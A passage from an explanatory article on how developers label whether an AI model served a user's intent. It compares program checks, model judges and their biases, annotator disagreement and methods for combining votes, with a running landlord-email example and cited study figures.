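A preset goal stays the same for the whole conversation, but people change their minds. The tenant might see her shortened email, decide the deadline sounds harsh and ask the assistant to remove it. A program that still searched for "Friday" would lower the assistant's score for doing as she asked.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that use websites on behalf of simulated users, measured a similar problem. Some users were originally instructed to submit something but asked the agent only for a draft or a chance to review first. When the agent stopped at that point, the users judged the task done in 62% of cases. After learning that nothing on the site had changed, the same users, who still had the original instruction, judged it done in only 7%. The benchmark uses the first rating to measure whether the agent served the user, because a check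 against the original goal counts a correct stop as a failure.

A program also cannot check a standard that nobody wrote down. An agent could ask Yusuf Rossi the same question five times before changing all of his orders correctly, and the database would show no problem. Zhou and colleagues found that people's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same for conversations that passed the database check and those that failed. The check measured none of these, though a customer may care about all of them.

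The researcher could add more standards to the goal, for example that the tenant's email should stay civil and sound like her. If the simulated tenant mentions these standards, the agent no longer has to infer them. If the researcher tells the simulated tenant not to mention them, the test is closer to real use, but the hidden standards are the researcher's guess at what a tenant would take for granted.

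## Labels from model judges

A program can search the tenant's email for "Friday", but it can't check whether the email still sounds like her. Developers often use a model judge for such questions, as OpenAI did with its graders for HealthBench and GDPval. A judge is fast and cheap, though its labels still come from a third party. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) reports that at Microsoft's search engine Bing, labels from GPT-4 cost about a twentieth as much as labels from ordinary crowdworkers.

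### From prompt to label

The prompt that Thomas and colleagues tested on a public collection of searches has most of the usual parts. It starts with a scale: 2 for a very helpful web page, 1 for a partly helpful one, and 0 for one that the search engine should never show. It then gives the search query, a description of what the searcher wanted, and the text of the page. The model's instructions are to consider the intent behind the search, score how well the page matches it and how trustworthy the page is, and then give an overall score. The model must answer with numbers in a fixed format, which a program converts into a label.

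For the landlord email, the prompt would contain the tenant's draft, her request, the shortened version and a question about whether the shortened version serves her intent. The judge would have no other information about her unless the developer added it.

A judge can score one response at a time or compare two. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, describes several designs. The simplest is given two responses and picks the better one. Another writes its own answer first, then analyses both responses before choosing. Reward models score each response separately, and the response with the higher score is taken as the better one.

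Scores depend heavily on how strict the judge is. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), two judges rated from 1 to 5 how well booking assistants adapted to a customer's personality. When the assistants had no information about personality, Gemma 4 gave an average score of 1.38 and GPT-5-mini gave 3.06. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.15. But the judges agreed closely (0.92) on which personality traits made the most difference when the assistant was told about them, so differences between a judge's scores can be more reliable than the scores themselves.

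*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to turn a judge's output into a number. If the judge answers immediately, the developer can read off the probability that the model assigns to each possible score. If the judge reasons first, that particular line of reasoning skews the probabilities, so the developer samples several complete answers and counts the verdicts. The second method takes more computation but usually produces better judgments.

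Suppose a judge gives the landlord email a 4 with probability 55%, a 3 with 15% and a 2 with 30%. The most likely score is 4 and the average is 3.25. If the developer counts 4 or more as having served the intent, the email passes on its most likely score but fails on its average.

### Do judges match people?

The claim that a model judge can stand in for human labellers goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert votes on answers to MT-bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and also used votes from thousands of visitors to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

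The experts' votes are third-party labels, so GPT-4's agreement with them shows only that it could replace another expert. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote their own prompts, so GPT-4's agreement with them is closer to a test of fidelity to user intent, though their votes have the weaknesses of any quick rating.

Recent studies often find that, when the criteria are clear, model judges agree with human annotators about as closely as the annotators agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges labelled scientific answers on three questions. Their kappas with five experts' combined labels were 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of the experts' kappas with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six annotators decided whether responses contained particular kinds of undesirable behaviour. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of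 the time, with a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the annotators' kappa with each other.

Average agreement can hide a serious weakness, though. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when a user challenges their answer. The judge matched an expert's labels 82.2% of the time, while a second expert matched the first 77.5% of the time. On one of the four questions, whether the model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, the judge's kappa with the expert was 0.52, close to the two experts' kappa of 0.54 with each other.

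The question seems to have been harder for the judge than for the experts. When both experts chose the same label, which should be the clearest cases, the judge agreed with them only 44.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.2% when Alnasser and colleagues merged the four labels into two, so most of the judge's disagreements with the experts were over the finer distinctions. Checking a judge on the items where people agree is a simple way to find this kind of problem.

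In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, so annotator noise can't explain much of the gap between their ratings and those of the study's two model judges.

### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

In the study of booking assistants, language models played both the assistants and the customers. Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini each compared pairs of conversations and, for each pair, chose the assistant the user would find more satisfying or called a tie. The prompt told them to ignore whether the booking succeeded and not to favour shorter conversations. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues then had two paid annotators judge each of 175 pairs by the same criteria. The table gives raw agreement, with kappa in brackets.

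| Ratings compared | Judges with annotators | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 59.0% (0.34) | 47.4% (0.19) |
| Without ties | 76.3% (0.53) | 65.1% (0.30) |
| Without ties, where the two judges agreed | 83.2% (0.66) | n/a |

Annotators called a tie in 22% of ratings, but Gemma 4 did so for 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini for 7.4%. A judge that never calls a tie will miss all of the annotators' ties, so ties account for about half of the 41% of ratings that the judges failed to match.

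Ties also explain some of the judges' lead over the annotators. A judge that never called a tie and was no better than a second annotator at picking winners would match 65.1% of the 78% of ratings that name a winner, or about 51% of all ratings. That is higher than the 47.4% agreement between two annotators, who can disagree whenever either of them calls a tie. However, the judges were still 11 points ahead when ties were left out.

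Some model judges do choose ties. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), the most common mismatch for most models was the model answering "hard to say" when the annotator took a side. The models also answered "hard to say" more often when annotators disagreed with each other.

We would expect the rest of the lead if judges predict the majority view. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a gentle version of the landlord email and 30% prefer a firm one. A judge that always picks the gentle version matches a random annotator 70% of the time. Two random annotators agree only 58% of the time, because both prefer the gentle version 49% of the time and both prefer the firm one 9% of the time. The judge is 12 points ahead without any information about the tenant, and its label is wrong if she wanted the firm version.

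More generally, if a share $p$ of annotators holds the majority view, the judge's lead is

$$p - \big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive whenever there is a majority that isn't unanimous, and it peaks at 12.5 points when $p$ is 75%.

The annotators in the booking study agreed on 65.1% of winners. At that level of agreement, a judge that always picked the majority's choice could match at most about 77.5% of their verdicts. The actual judges matched 76.3%, so they predicted the annotators' verdicts about as well as any labeller could. But the customers were language models and no real user rated anything, so the study can't show whether the judges could predict what a user wanted.

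Scoring a judge against the majority vote but annotators against each other can exaggerate the judge's advantage. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time, and the average annotator did so 65.2% of the time. This fairer comparison gives the judge a lead of about 7 points, whereas comparing its 72.0% with the 56.0% agreement between pairs of annotators gives a lead of 16 points.

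*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect by keeping the models' labels fixed and replacing individual annotators with their majority vote, which raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average. The paper warns that a majority can override a reasonable minority interpretation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) rely on such a comparison in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. To support using a model to label the values in a text, they cite earlier work in which models matched the human consensus more often than individual annotators agreed.

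### A judge chosen by its fit to users' feedback

Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Bing's labellers against first-party labels. Employees, contractors and members of the public marked results from their own searches as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time they searched. These labels gave about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. Microsoft then chose the model and prompt whose scores best matched those preferences.

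| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowdworkers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowdworkers | n/a | 1 |
| Best crowdworkers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences better than Microsoft's own staff did. This is much better evidence that a judge can infer intent than agreement with annotators would be. The result is for the best prompt from private experiments, and selecting that prompt may have inflated it slightly. Web search is also a fairly easy case, because the model learned from web text and the test searches came with descriptions of what the searcher needed. Thomas and colleagues expect labels to be less accurate without those descriptions.

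They also tested 32 versions of the prompt on 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from the public collection. The assessors who labelled these documents had written the queries themselves, but the searches were invented. Kappa between the model and the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the prompt. Asking for separate scores on topic and trustworthiness before the overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Asking the model to imitate five raters lowered it by 0.13, and telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered it by 0.04.

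Thomas and colleagues then wrote 42 paraphrases of the best prompt. The original had a kappa of 0.64, and the paraphrases ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One of the best was a shorter, plainer version that replaced "highly relevant" with "great match", but they found nothing in the wording that predicted which versions did well.

A developer can use this variation to find a better prompt, but needs reliable labels to tell a prompt that scores 0.50 from one that scores 0.72. When Thomas and colleagues picked the paraphrase that scored best on a random half of the data, it beat the original prompt on the other half in 989 of 1,000 trials.

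Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. With the best of the 32 prompts, GPT-4 called 44% of documents irrelevant, compared with 33% for the assessors. The assessors agreed with 94% of its "relevant" labels but only 68% of its "irrelevant" labels. If a judge of intent fidelity made similar errors, many of the failures it recorded would be responses that had served the user.

Microsoft keeps checking the judge after choosing it. Each week, trained assessors relabel a sample, and a team investigates any change in how often the assessors' labels differ from the model's. Large changes are rare, and the team decides the model's label is right about as often as the assessor's.

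### Requests that depend on the person

People who make the same request for a travel plan or a gift idea may want very different answers. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on this kind of request in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*. They used 6,474 assistant responses that 90 users in China had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, gifts, recipes or ways to learn a skill.

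Five judges had no information about the user's history. Another received a summary of how the same user had rated responses to other kinds of tasks, including what had separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5. A program then adjusted that judge's scores to match the user's past distribution of ratings.

| Method | Weighted kappa with the user | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Five judges without the user's history | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
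| The user's score for a similar earlier turn | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Judge with the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the share of dissatisfied turns that a judge finds with the share of its "dissatisfied" labels that are right. If both shares were equal, the best judge's F1 of 0.37 would mean that it missed 63% of dissatisfied turns and that 63% of its "dissatisfied" labels were wrong.

Reusing an old score gave a higher kappa than any judge without the user's history. Much of the gain in kappa from the user's history may therefore come from knowing how strictly they rate rather than what they want. But the history helped with more than strictness, because the judge that had it was also the best at finding turns where the user was dissatisfied.

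All of these judges used Qwen3-8B, a small model. On a subset of 20 users, replacing it with GPT-5.4-mini raised the history-based judge's kappa from 0.34 to 0.42. Larger models would probably do better still, but the study doesn't test a strong judge without the history.

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", the informal way people try out models on their own tasks. They had language models rewrite coding problems to suit invented users, such as a beginner or an advanced developer. Model judges then compared pairs of answers from each user's point of view. Six graduate students repeated some of the comparisons.

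| Prompts | Judges with each other | Students with each other | Students with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.9% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| Personalised | 100% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The bottom row covers only eight comparisons, so it is weak evidence that judges agree on something people can't see. Itzhak and colleagues had also selected comparisons on which at least two judges agreed, which makes the 100% unsurprising. The students found the task exhausting, and some skimmed the longer answers. They were also guessing at someone else's preferences, so their labels could not have settled who was right. Itzhak and colleagues call the personalised result inconclusive and say they can't rule out a bias shared by the judges.

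### Self-preference, position and length

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported in 2023 that model judges may be biased towards their own answers, longer answers, or answers in certain positions in the prompt.

A model judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of wins that a judge gave itself with the share that a panel of three other models gave it. The smallest model tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave itself 41.7 points more than the panel did. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the difference was 2.1 points. The panel matched human verdicts on only 74 of 100 comparisons, so the 2.1-point difference may not reflect a real bias.

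Familiar style seems to cause some of the preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the excess for one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

Newer models may still favour their own responses when they act as judges. In one of Itzhak and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 58% of the time when both models were on the panel of three judges. With both removed from the panel, GPT-5.1 won only 40% of the time, but that left a single judge, whose preferences could explain the change.

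Developers can control for position by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Itzhak and colleagues did this and normally used the judge's stated confidence to decide between contradictory verdicts. When they counted contradictions as ties instead, the share of ties barely changed for GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, but it rose from 4% to 20% in one set of comparisons between two similar Qwen models. Order probably matters most when the answers are close in quality.

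A preference for long answers would be especially harmful for the tenant, who asked for a shorter email. Thomas and colleagues found no practical effect of document length on their judge, but other researchers have often found that judges favour longer responses. Maia Polo and colleagues correct for such biases with a model of the form

$$Z^{l} = \beta Z^{h} + \gamma^{\top} X$$

where $Z^{h}$ is how highly people rate a response, $Z^{l}$ is how highly the judge rates it, and $X$ lists features such as length. The weights $\gamma$ measure how far each feature shifts the judge's rating away from people's. With a small set of human labels, a developer can estimate the weights and work backwards from the judge's rating to the human one. People may also like some extra detail, so removing the judge's whole preference for length could move it further from them. But if the human labels come from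 annotators, the correction makes the judge resemble annotators, whether or not they understood the user.

### When two judges agree

Suppose two judges each give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so a label they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, but their shared label is right only 80% of the time. Very high agreement between two mediocre judges therefore suggests that they share errors.

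In the booking study, agreement between the two judges did help to identify the pairs with a clear winner, at least in the annotators' view. The judges agreed on 74% of pairs, and on those pairs they matched the annotators' choice of winner 83.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% overall.

Adding judges doesn't always help. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which labelled harmful posts about elections, taking a majority vote of five models slightly lowered agreement with crowdworkers. Averaging four judges in GAUGE didn't help either. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes if they learned from similar text.

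Judges can also make the same error because their prompts all leave out the same fact. If two judges are given only the tenant's draft, and not her preference for keeping things friendly, both may choose the firmer email. A third judge with the same prompt would probably choose it too, but one sentence from the tenant could change all three verdicts. To estimate how often the judges are right when they agree, a developer can take a random sample of the responses they agree on and ask the users who made those requests whether the labels are correct.

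## Why annotators disagree and how their labels are combined

When one annotator passes the tenant's shortened email and another fails it, the developer has to record a label. The best choice depends on why they disagreed. If one annotator overlooked the missing deadline, her label is a mistake. If the two had different ideas of what the tenant meant by "shorter", they would have disagreed even if both had read more carefully.

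### What splits annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual votes from two datasets of paired responses, mostly to prompts from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The datasets' creators originally published only combined labels, and left out the HelpSteer2 pairs with the most disagreement.

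Zhang and colleagues counted annotators as split on a pair of responses if they preferred different ones and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. Annotators split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They had strong preferences on both sides for 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read 100 split pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement. The table gives the share of split pairs that each cause affected, with an invented example for the landlord email. More than one cause can affect a pair.

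| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | How it could split annotators on the landlord email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | "Shorter" could mean losing a few sentences or cutting to three lines |
| Length | 38% | 44% | One wants the phone calls mentioned, the other finds them padding |
| Format | 20% | 32% | One likes a list of dates, the other prefers paragraphs |
| Taste | 14% | 22% | One likes a warm tone, the other a brisk one |
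| Complexity | 10% | 10% | One likes legal terms, the other plain words |
| Refusals | 20% | 4% | One response adds a threat to withhold rent, the other declines to |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | One notices the missing deadline, the other doesn't |

*Diverging Preferences* divides refusals into four categories, and the table gives the most common one in each dataset.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Length and format clearly matter, but the share of disagreements attributed to each cause is uncertain. When three of the researchers labelled the causes of 50 new disagreements from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. A visible difference in length also doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. The "errors" row counts flaws in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. If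 an annotator clicks the wrong button, neither response will show it, so a researcher could easily attribute the vote to preference. Mistakes by annotators may therefore be more common than the table suggests.

### Mistakes and rival readings

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors from "human label variation", its term for legitimate disagreement. Errors come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a confusing interface, and better training or clearer guidelines can prevent many of them. For example, telling annotators to check that every date in the tenant's draft survives would stop them from overlooking the deadline.

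Guidelines can't settle rival readings of a request in the same way. If the developer told annotators that the deadline matters more than the phone calls, they would agree, but their labels would reflect the developer's guess about what the tenant wanted.

Kraus and Kroll sort labelling tasks by how subjective they are. The question of whether an email is under 100 words has one right answer, so any disagreement means someone made a mistake. Guidelines can mostly define what counts as a civil email, though reasonable people will differ over borderline cases. Whether an email is good depends on the annotator's own experience, and they argue that tasks like this have no single correct label.

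Intent fidelity doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because annotators have to draw on their own experience to judge it, yet there is usually a fact about what the tenant wanted. Two annotators can interpret her request differently and both be reasonable, even if only one is right about what she wanted.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

The traditional view is that every item has one true label, and that developers should average away the disagreement that obscures it. Some results on preference data fit this view. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, whose developers collected three labels for each pair of responses. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs matched 70.9% of the labels on other unanimous pairs. A model trained on one random label per pair, including disputed pairs, matched 71.0%. The disputed labels evidently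 did little harm, as we would expect if labelling errors cancel out over a large dataset. However, the labels measured how engaging a response was, and the developers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

By contrast, Xu and colleagues argue that combining votes into one label creates an artificial consensus, and that preserving variation should be an end in itself. They want developers to recruit annotators who reflect the population a model will serve, and to publish each annotator's labels.

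Ali, Zhao and colleagues (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, 2025) tested whether keeping disagreement improves training. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. Raters differed on 85% of responses. The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

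| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information. They may be right, but their results also fit the traditional view that disagreement is error. An average of three noisy ratings is more accurate than one rating, so it should work better even if that view is correct. Requiring full agreement also left only about 260 of the 1,761 responses to learn from, which would weaken training in either case. A less toxic model also isn't necessarily closer to what its raters wanted.

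In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept more than one response. Twenty participants in Malaysia judged responses to 107 prompts, with three responses and three participants per prompt. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses, so a developer who kept only one would discard another that most people accepted. For instance, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers, 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the wider federation.

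The 79% is weaker evidence of shared viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but not that they do so for the same reasons.

Much of this dispute concerns labels such as toxicity, which should partly capture the annotators' own reactions. An intent-fidelity label concerns what the user wanted, so neither the majority nor the dissenters are entitled to have the tenant's email reflect their tastes. Their disagreement is still useful because it suggests that her request left something out.

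### Turning several votes into a label

Suppose two annotators pass the landlord email and a third fails it. The label depends on how the developer combines their votes.

| Method | Label for the email | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Served the intent | Annotators are usually right and err independently |
| Dawid-Skene model | Depends on who dissented | Annotators have stable error rates and err independently |
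| Senior annotator | Whatever she decides | She understands the user better than the others do |
| Most severe label | Did not serve the intent | A missed failure costs more than a false alarm |
| Full distribution | Two thirds served, one third not | The split is worth learning from |
| Discarding split items | None | The remaining items are enough for the purpose |

### Majority vote

Suppose three annotators are each right about 80% of responses, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

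$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and more annotators would raise it further. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument in 1785, and *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys the many results that followed.

If all three annotators misread the user in the same way, that gain disappears and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Most real projects probably fall somewhere in between. For example, if the request misleads all three annotators on 15% of responses and their other errors are independent, each annotator can still be right 80% of the time overall, but the majority will be right only 84% of the time. Adding more annotators could not raise this above 85%, because the same 15% of responses would mislead them too.

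Dietrich and List explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* why such a ceiling is hard to avoid. Condorcet's result requires each vote to depend directly on the truth, but real jurors all respond to the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Annotators who read the same draft and request are in a similar position. In Chu and colleagues' study of search conversations, users sided with the lone dissenter in more than a third of split votes.

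Researchers can express shared errors as a loss of votes. If the errors of $n$ labellers have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much evidence as this number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges had an average error correlation ($\rho$) of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. A developer needs trusted labels for some of the items to calculate $\rho$.

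### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same say as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, where doctors may make different errors. A typical version works as follows:

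1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Use the provisional answers to estimate how common each true label is, and how often each annotator gives each label when a particular answer is correct.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For an item with true label $z$ and votes $y$,

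$$\Pr(z = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ would vote as she did if the true label were $k$.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the model overturns the majority. We can apply their numbers to intent fidelity by supposing that 20% of responses fail the user and that the three annotators have these habits:

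| Annotator | Vote on this response | Says "failed" when the response failed | Says "failed" when it served the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed | 75% | 40% |
| B | Failed | 65% | 30% |
| C | Served | 90% | 20% |

The weight for "failed" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. The weight for "served" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives an 11% chance that the response failed, although two of the three annotators said it had. The chance is low partly because the model gives more weight to C's vote, as C is more reliable, and partly because failures are rare. If half of all responses failed, the chance would be 34%.

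The model assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If most annotators share a misreading, the model can penalise someone who reads correctly. Suppose most annotators ignore deadlines and one always notices a missing deadline. She will keep disagreeing with the provisional answers, so the model will rate her as unreliable even though she understands tenants better than her colleagues do.

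The Dawid-Skene model also needs a lot of data. On a five-point scale, it has to estimate 25 error rates for each annotator. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined five model judges' scores for news summaries and measured how well the results correlated with human ratings. On all 1,600 summaries, the Dawid-Skene model reached a correlation of 0.555 and a plain average reached 0.521. On samples of 50, Dawid-Skene was barely ahead, at 0.529 against 0.526. Ahn's alternative describes each judge with five numbers instead of 25 and still reached 0.550 on the small samples.

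### Senior annotators and the most severe label

A project can instead ask a senior annotator to settle disputes, or have the annotators discuss a case until they agree. This helps when someone has missed a detail such as the deadline, but much less when the request is unclear, because the senior annotator reads the same text as everyone else. In Chu and colleagues' study, the senior annotator's grades matched the users' only slightly more often than the original annotators' grades did.

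A final ruling can also hide disagreement. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding decision but formally record dissenting opinions. A dataset could likewise label the landlord email "served" and keep the dissenting vote and the reason for it.

Keeping the most severe label, as OpenAI did when it screened SWE-bench Verified, suits a developer who worries more about missed failures than about false alarms. Suppose each annotator misses 20% of failed responses and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

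| Rule | Failed responses missed | Good responses wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Most severe of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Taking the most severe label any annotator gives catches almost every failure, but it also marks many good responses as failures. This matters most when failures are rare. If 5% of responses fail the user, about 84% of those marked as failures will be good. Adding more annotators would raise that percentage.

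### Keeping the whole split

A soft label records the distribution of votes instead of a single verdict. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives a simple recipe, which counts each tie as half a vote for both sides. Suppose two annotators prefer the landlord email with the deadline, one prefers the email without it and one calls a tie. The soft label $p$ for the version with the deadline is then 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. A reward model can learn from it by minimising

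$$-p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $r_A$ is the score for the version with the deadline and $r_B$ the score for the version without it. The loss is lowest when the model predicts a 62.5% chance that an annotator prefers A.

Soft labels have had mixed results. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments that leave part of their reasoning unstated. With soft labels, a model found 70.6% of the implicit cases, where annotators disagreed most, up from 60.8%, but the training objective also changed. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, training on soft labels or individual votes had less effect on a model's overall agreement with annotators than on which comments they agreed about.

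A reward model may not learn which items people disagree on, even when its training data includes every vote. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual votes. With both kinds, the gap between the scores of two responses was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Using small gaps to identify the pairs they disagreed on gave an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

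A single score cannot represent this kind of split. If two emails have equal scores, annotators may find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict both an average score and a spread for each response. On MultiPref, this raised the AUC for detecting such splits to 0.62 without making the model worse at picking the preferred response. This is useful progress, but detection is still far from reliable.

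A model judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators were split, about the same as the 73% where they agreed on a winner. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, responses that covered several readings scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, while responses that asked for clarification scored 6.9. An assistant that sensibly asked the tenant whether to keep the deadline could therefore get a lower score for asking.

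### Discarding disputed items

Developers can also drop the items on which annotators disagree. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this for *BenchPreS*, a benchmark that tests whether assistants set aside a user's stored preferences when they don't suit the situation. A user may like jokes and emojis in chat, for example, but they don't belong in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited each situation, and the benchmark includes only the labels on which all three agreed.

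They agreed unanimously on 94.3% of the candidate preferences, and this filter removed the rest. They also cut the number of situations from 49 to 39, dropping those where the right answer could depend on relationships or culture, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner.

The remaining labels make a model's errors easier to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences it should have suppressed, and borderline labels are unlikely to explain many of these errors. But the benchmark can't show how the model would handle the message to an ex-partner, where a misplaced joke could do damage. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture informal or socially delicate communication.

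In *CharacterFlywheel*, training on pairs where all annotators agreed raised one reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on a test set of such unanimous pairs, but its accuracy stayed at 59.0% on a test set with one random label per pair. The unanimous test revealed the improvement better, but its 70.9% greatly overstates how often the model would match an annotator on an ordinary pair.

Filtering by agreement also leaves shared errors in place. Three independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time will be unanimous on 52% of responses, and 98.5% of those labels will be right. If the request instead misleads all three on 15% of responses, as in the earlier example, they will be unanimous on 86%, but only 83% of those labels will be right. A majority vote on every response would be slightly more accurate, because the majority labelled most of the discarded responses correctly.

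For intent fidelity, the discarded items probably include many of the requests where it is hardest to tell what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks that use model judges. They examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, and found that eight were underspecified. Kraus and Kroll mention moving difficult items to a separate test set instead. A developer could use such a set to test whether the assistant notices that a request is ambiguous and asks about it.

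## How rubrics change labels and agreement

Majority votes and filters deal with disagreement after it has happened. Developers can also try to prevent it by giving labellers a rubric that replaces the question "did this serve the user?" with several narrower ones.

### One score or four criteria

Suppose one annotator gives the landlord email 4 out of 5 and another gives it 2, and the developer can't tell why. The table shows how the same two annotators might answer four narrower questions.

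| Criterion | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the email clearly shorter? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it accurate and civil? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it still sound like the tenant? | Yes | No |
| Does it ask for a repair by Friday? | No | No |

They now agree on three answers out of four. Both had noticed the missing deadline, but the first annotator thought it mattered less.

Even with the rubric, the developer has to decide how much the deadline matters when turning the answers into a label. If the developer counts the "yes" answers, the email gets 3 out of 4 from one annotator and 2 out of 4 from the other. If the developer requires a "yes" on every criterion, it fails with both. The developer also had to guess that the deadline was worth a question, much as doctors decided which criteria belonged in HealthBench.

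### What an overall score can hide

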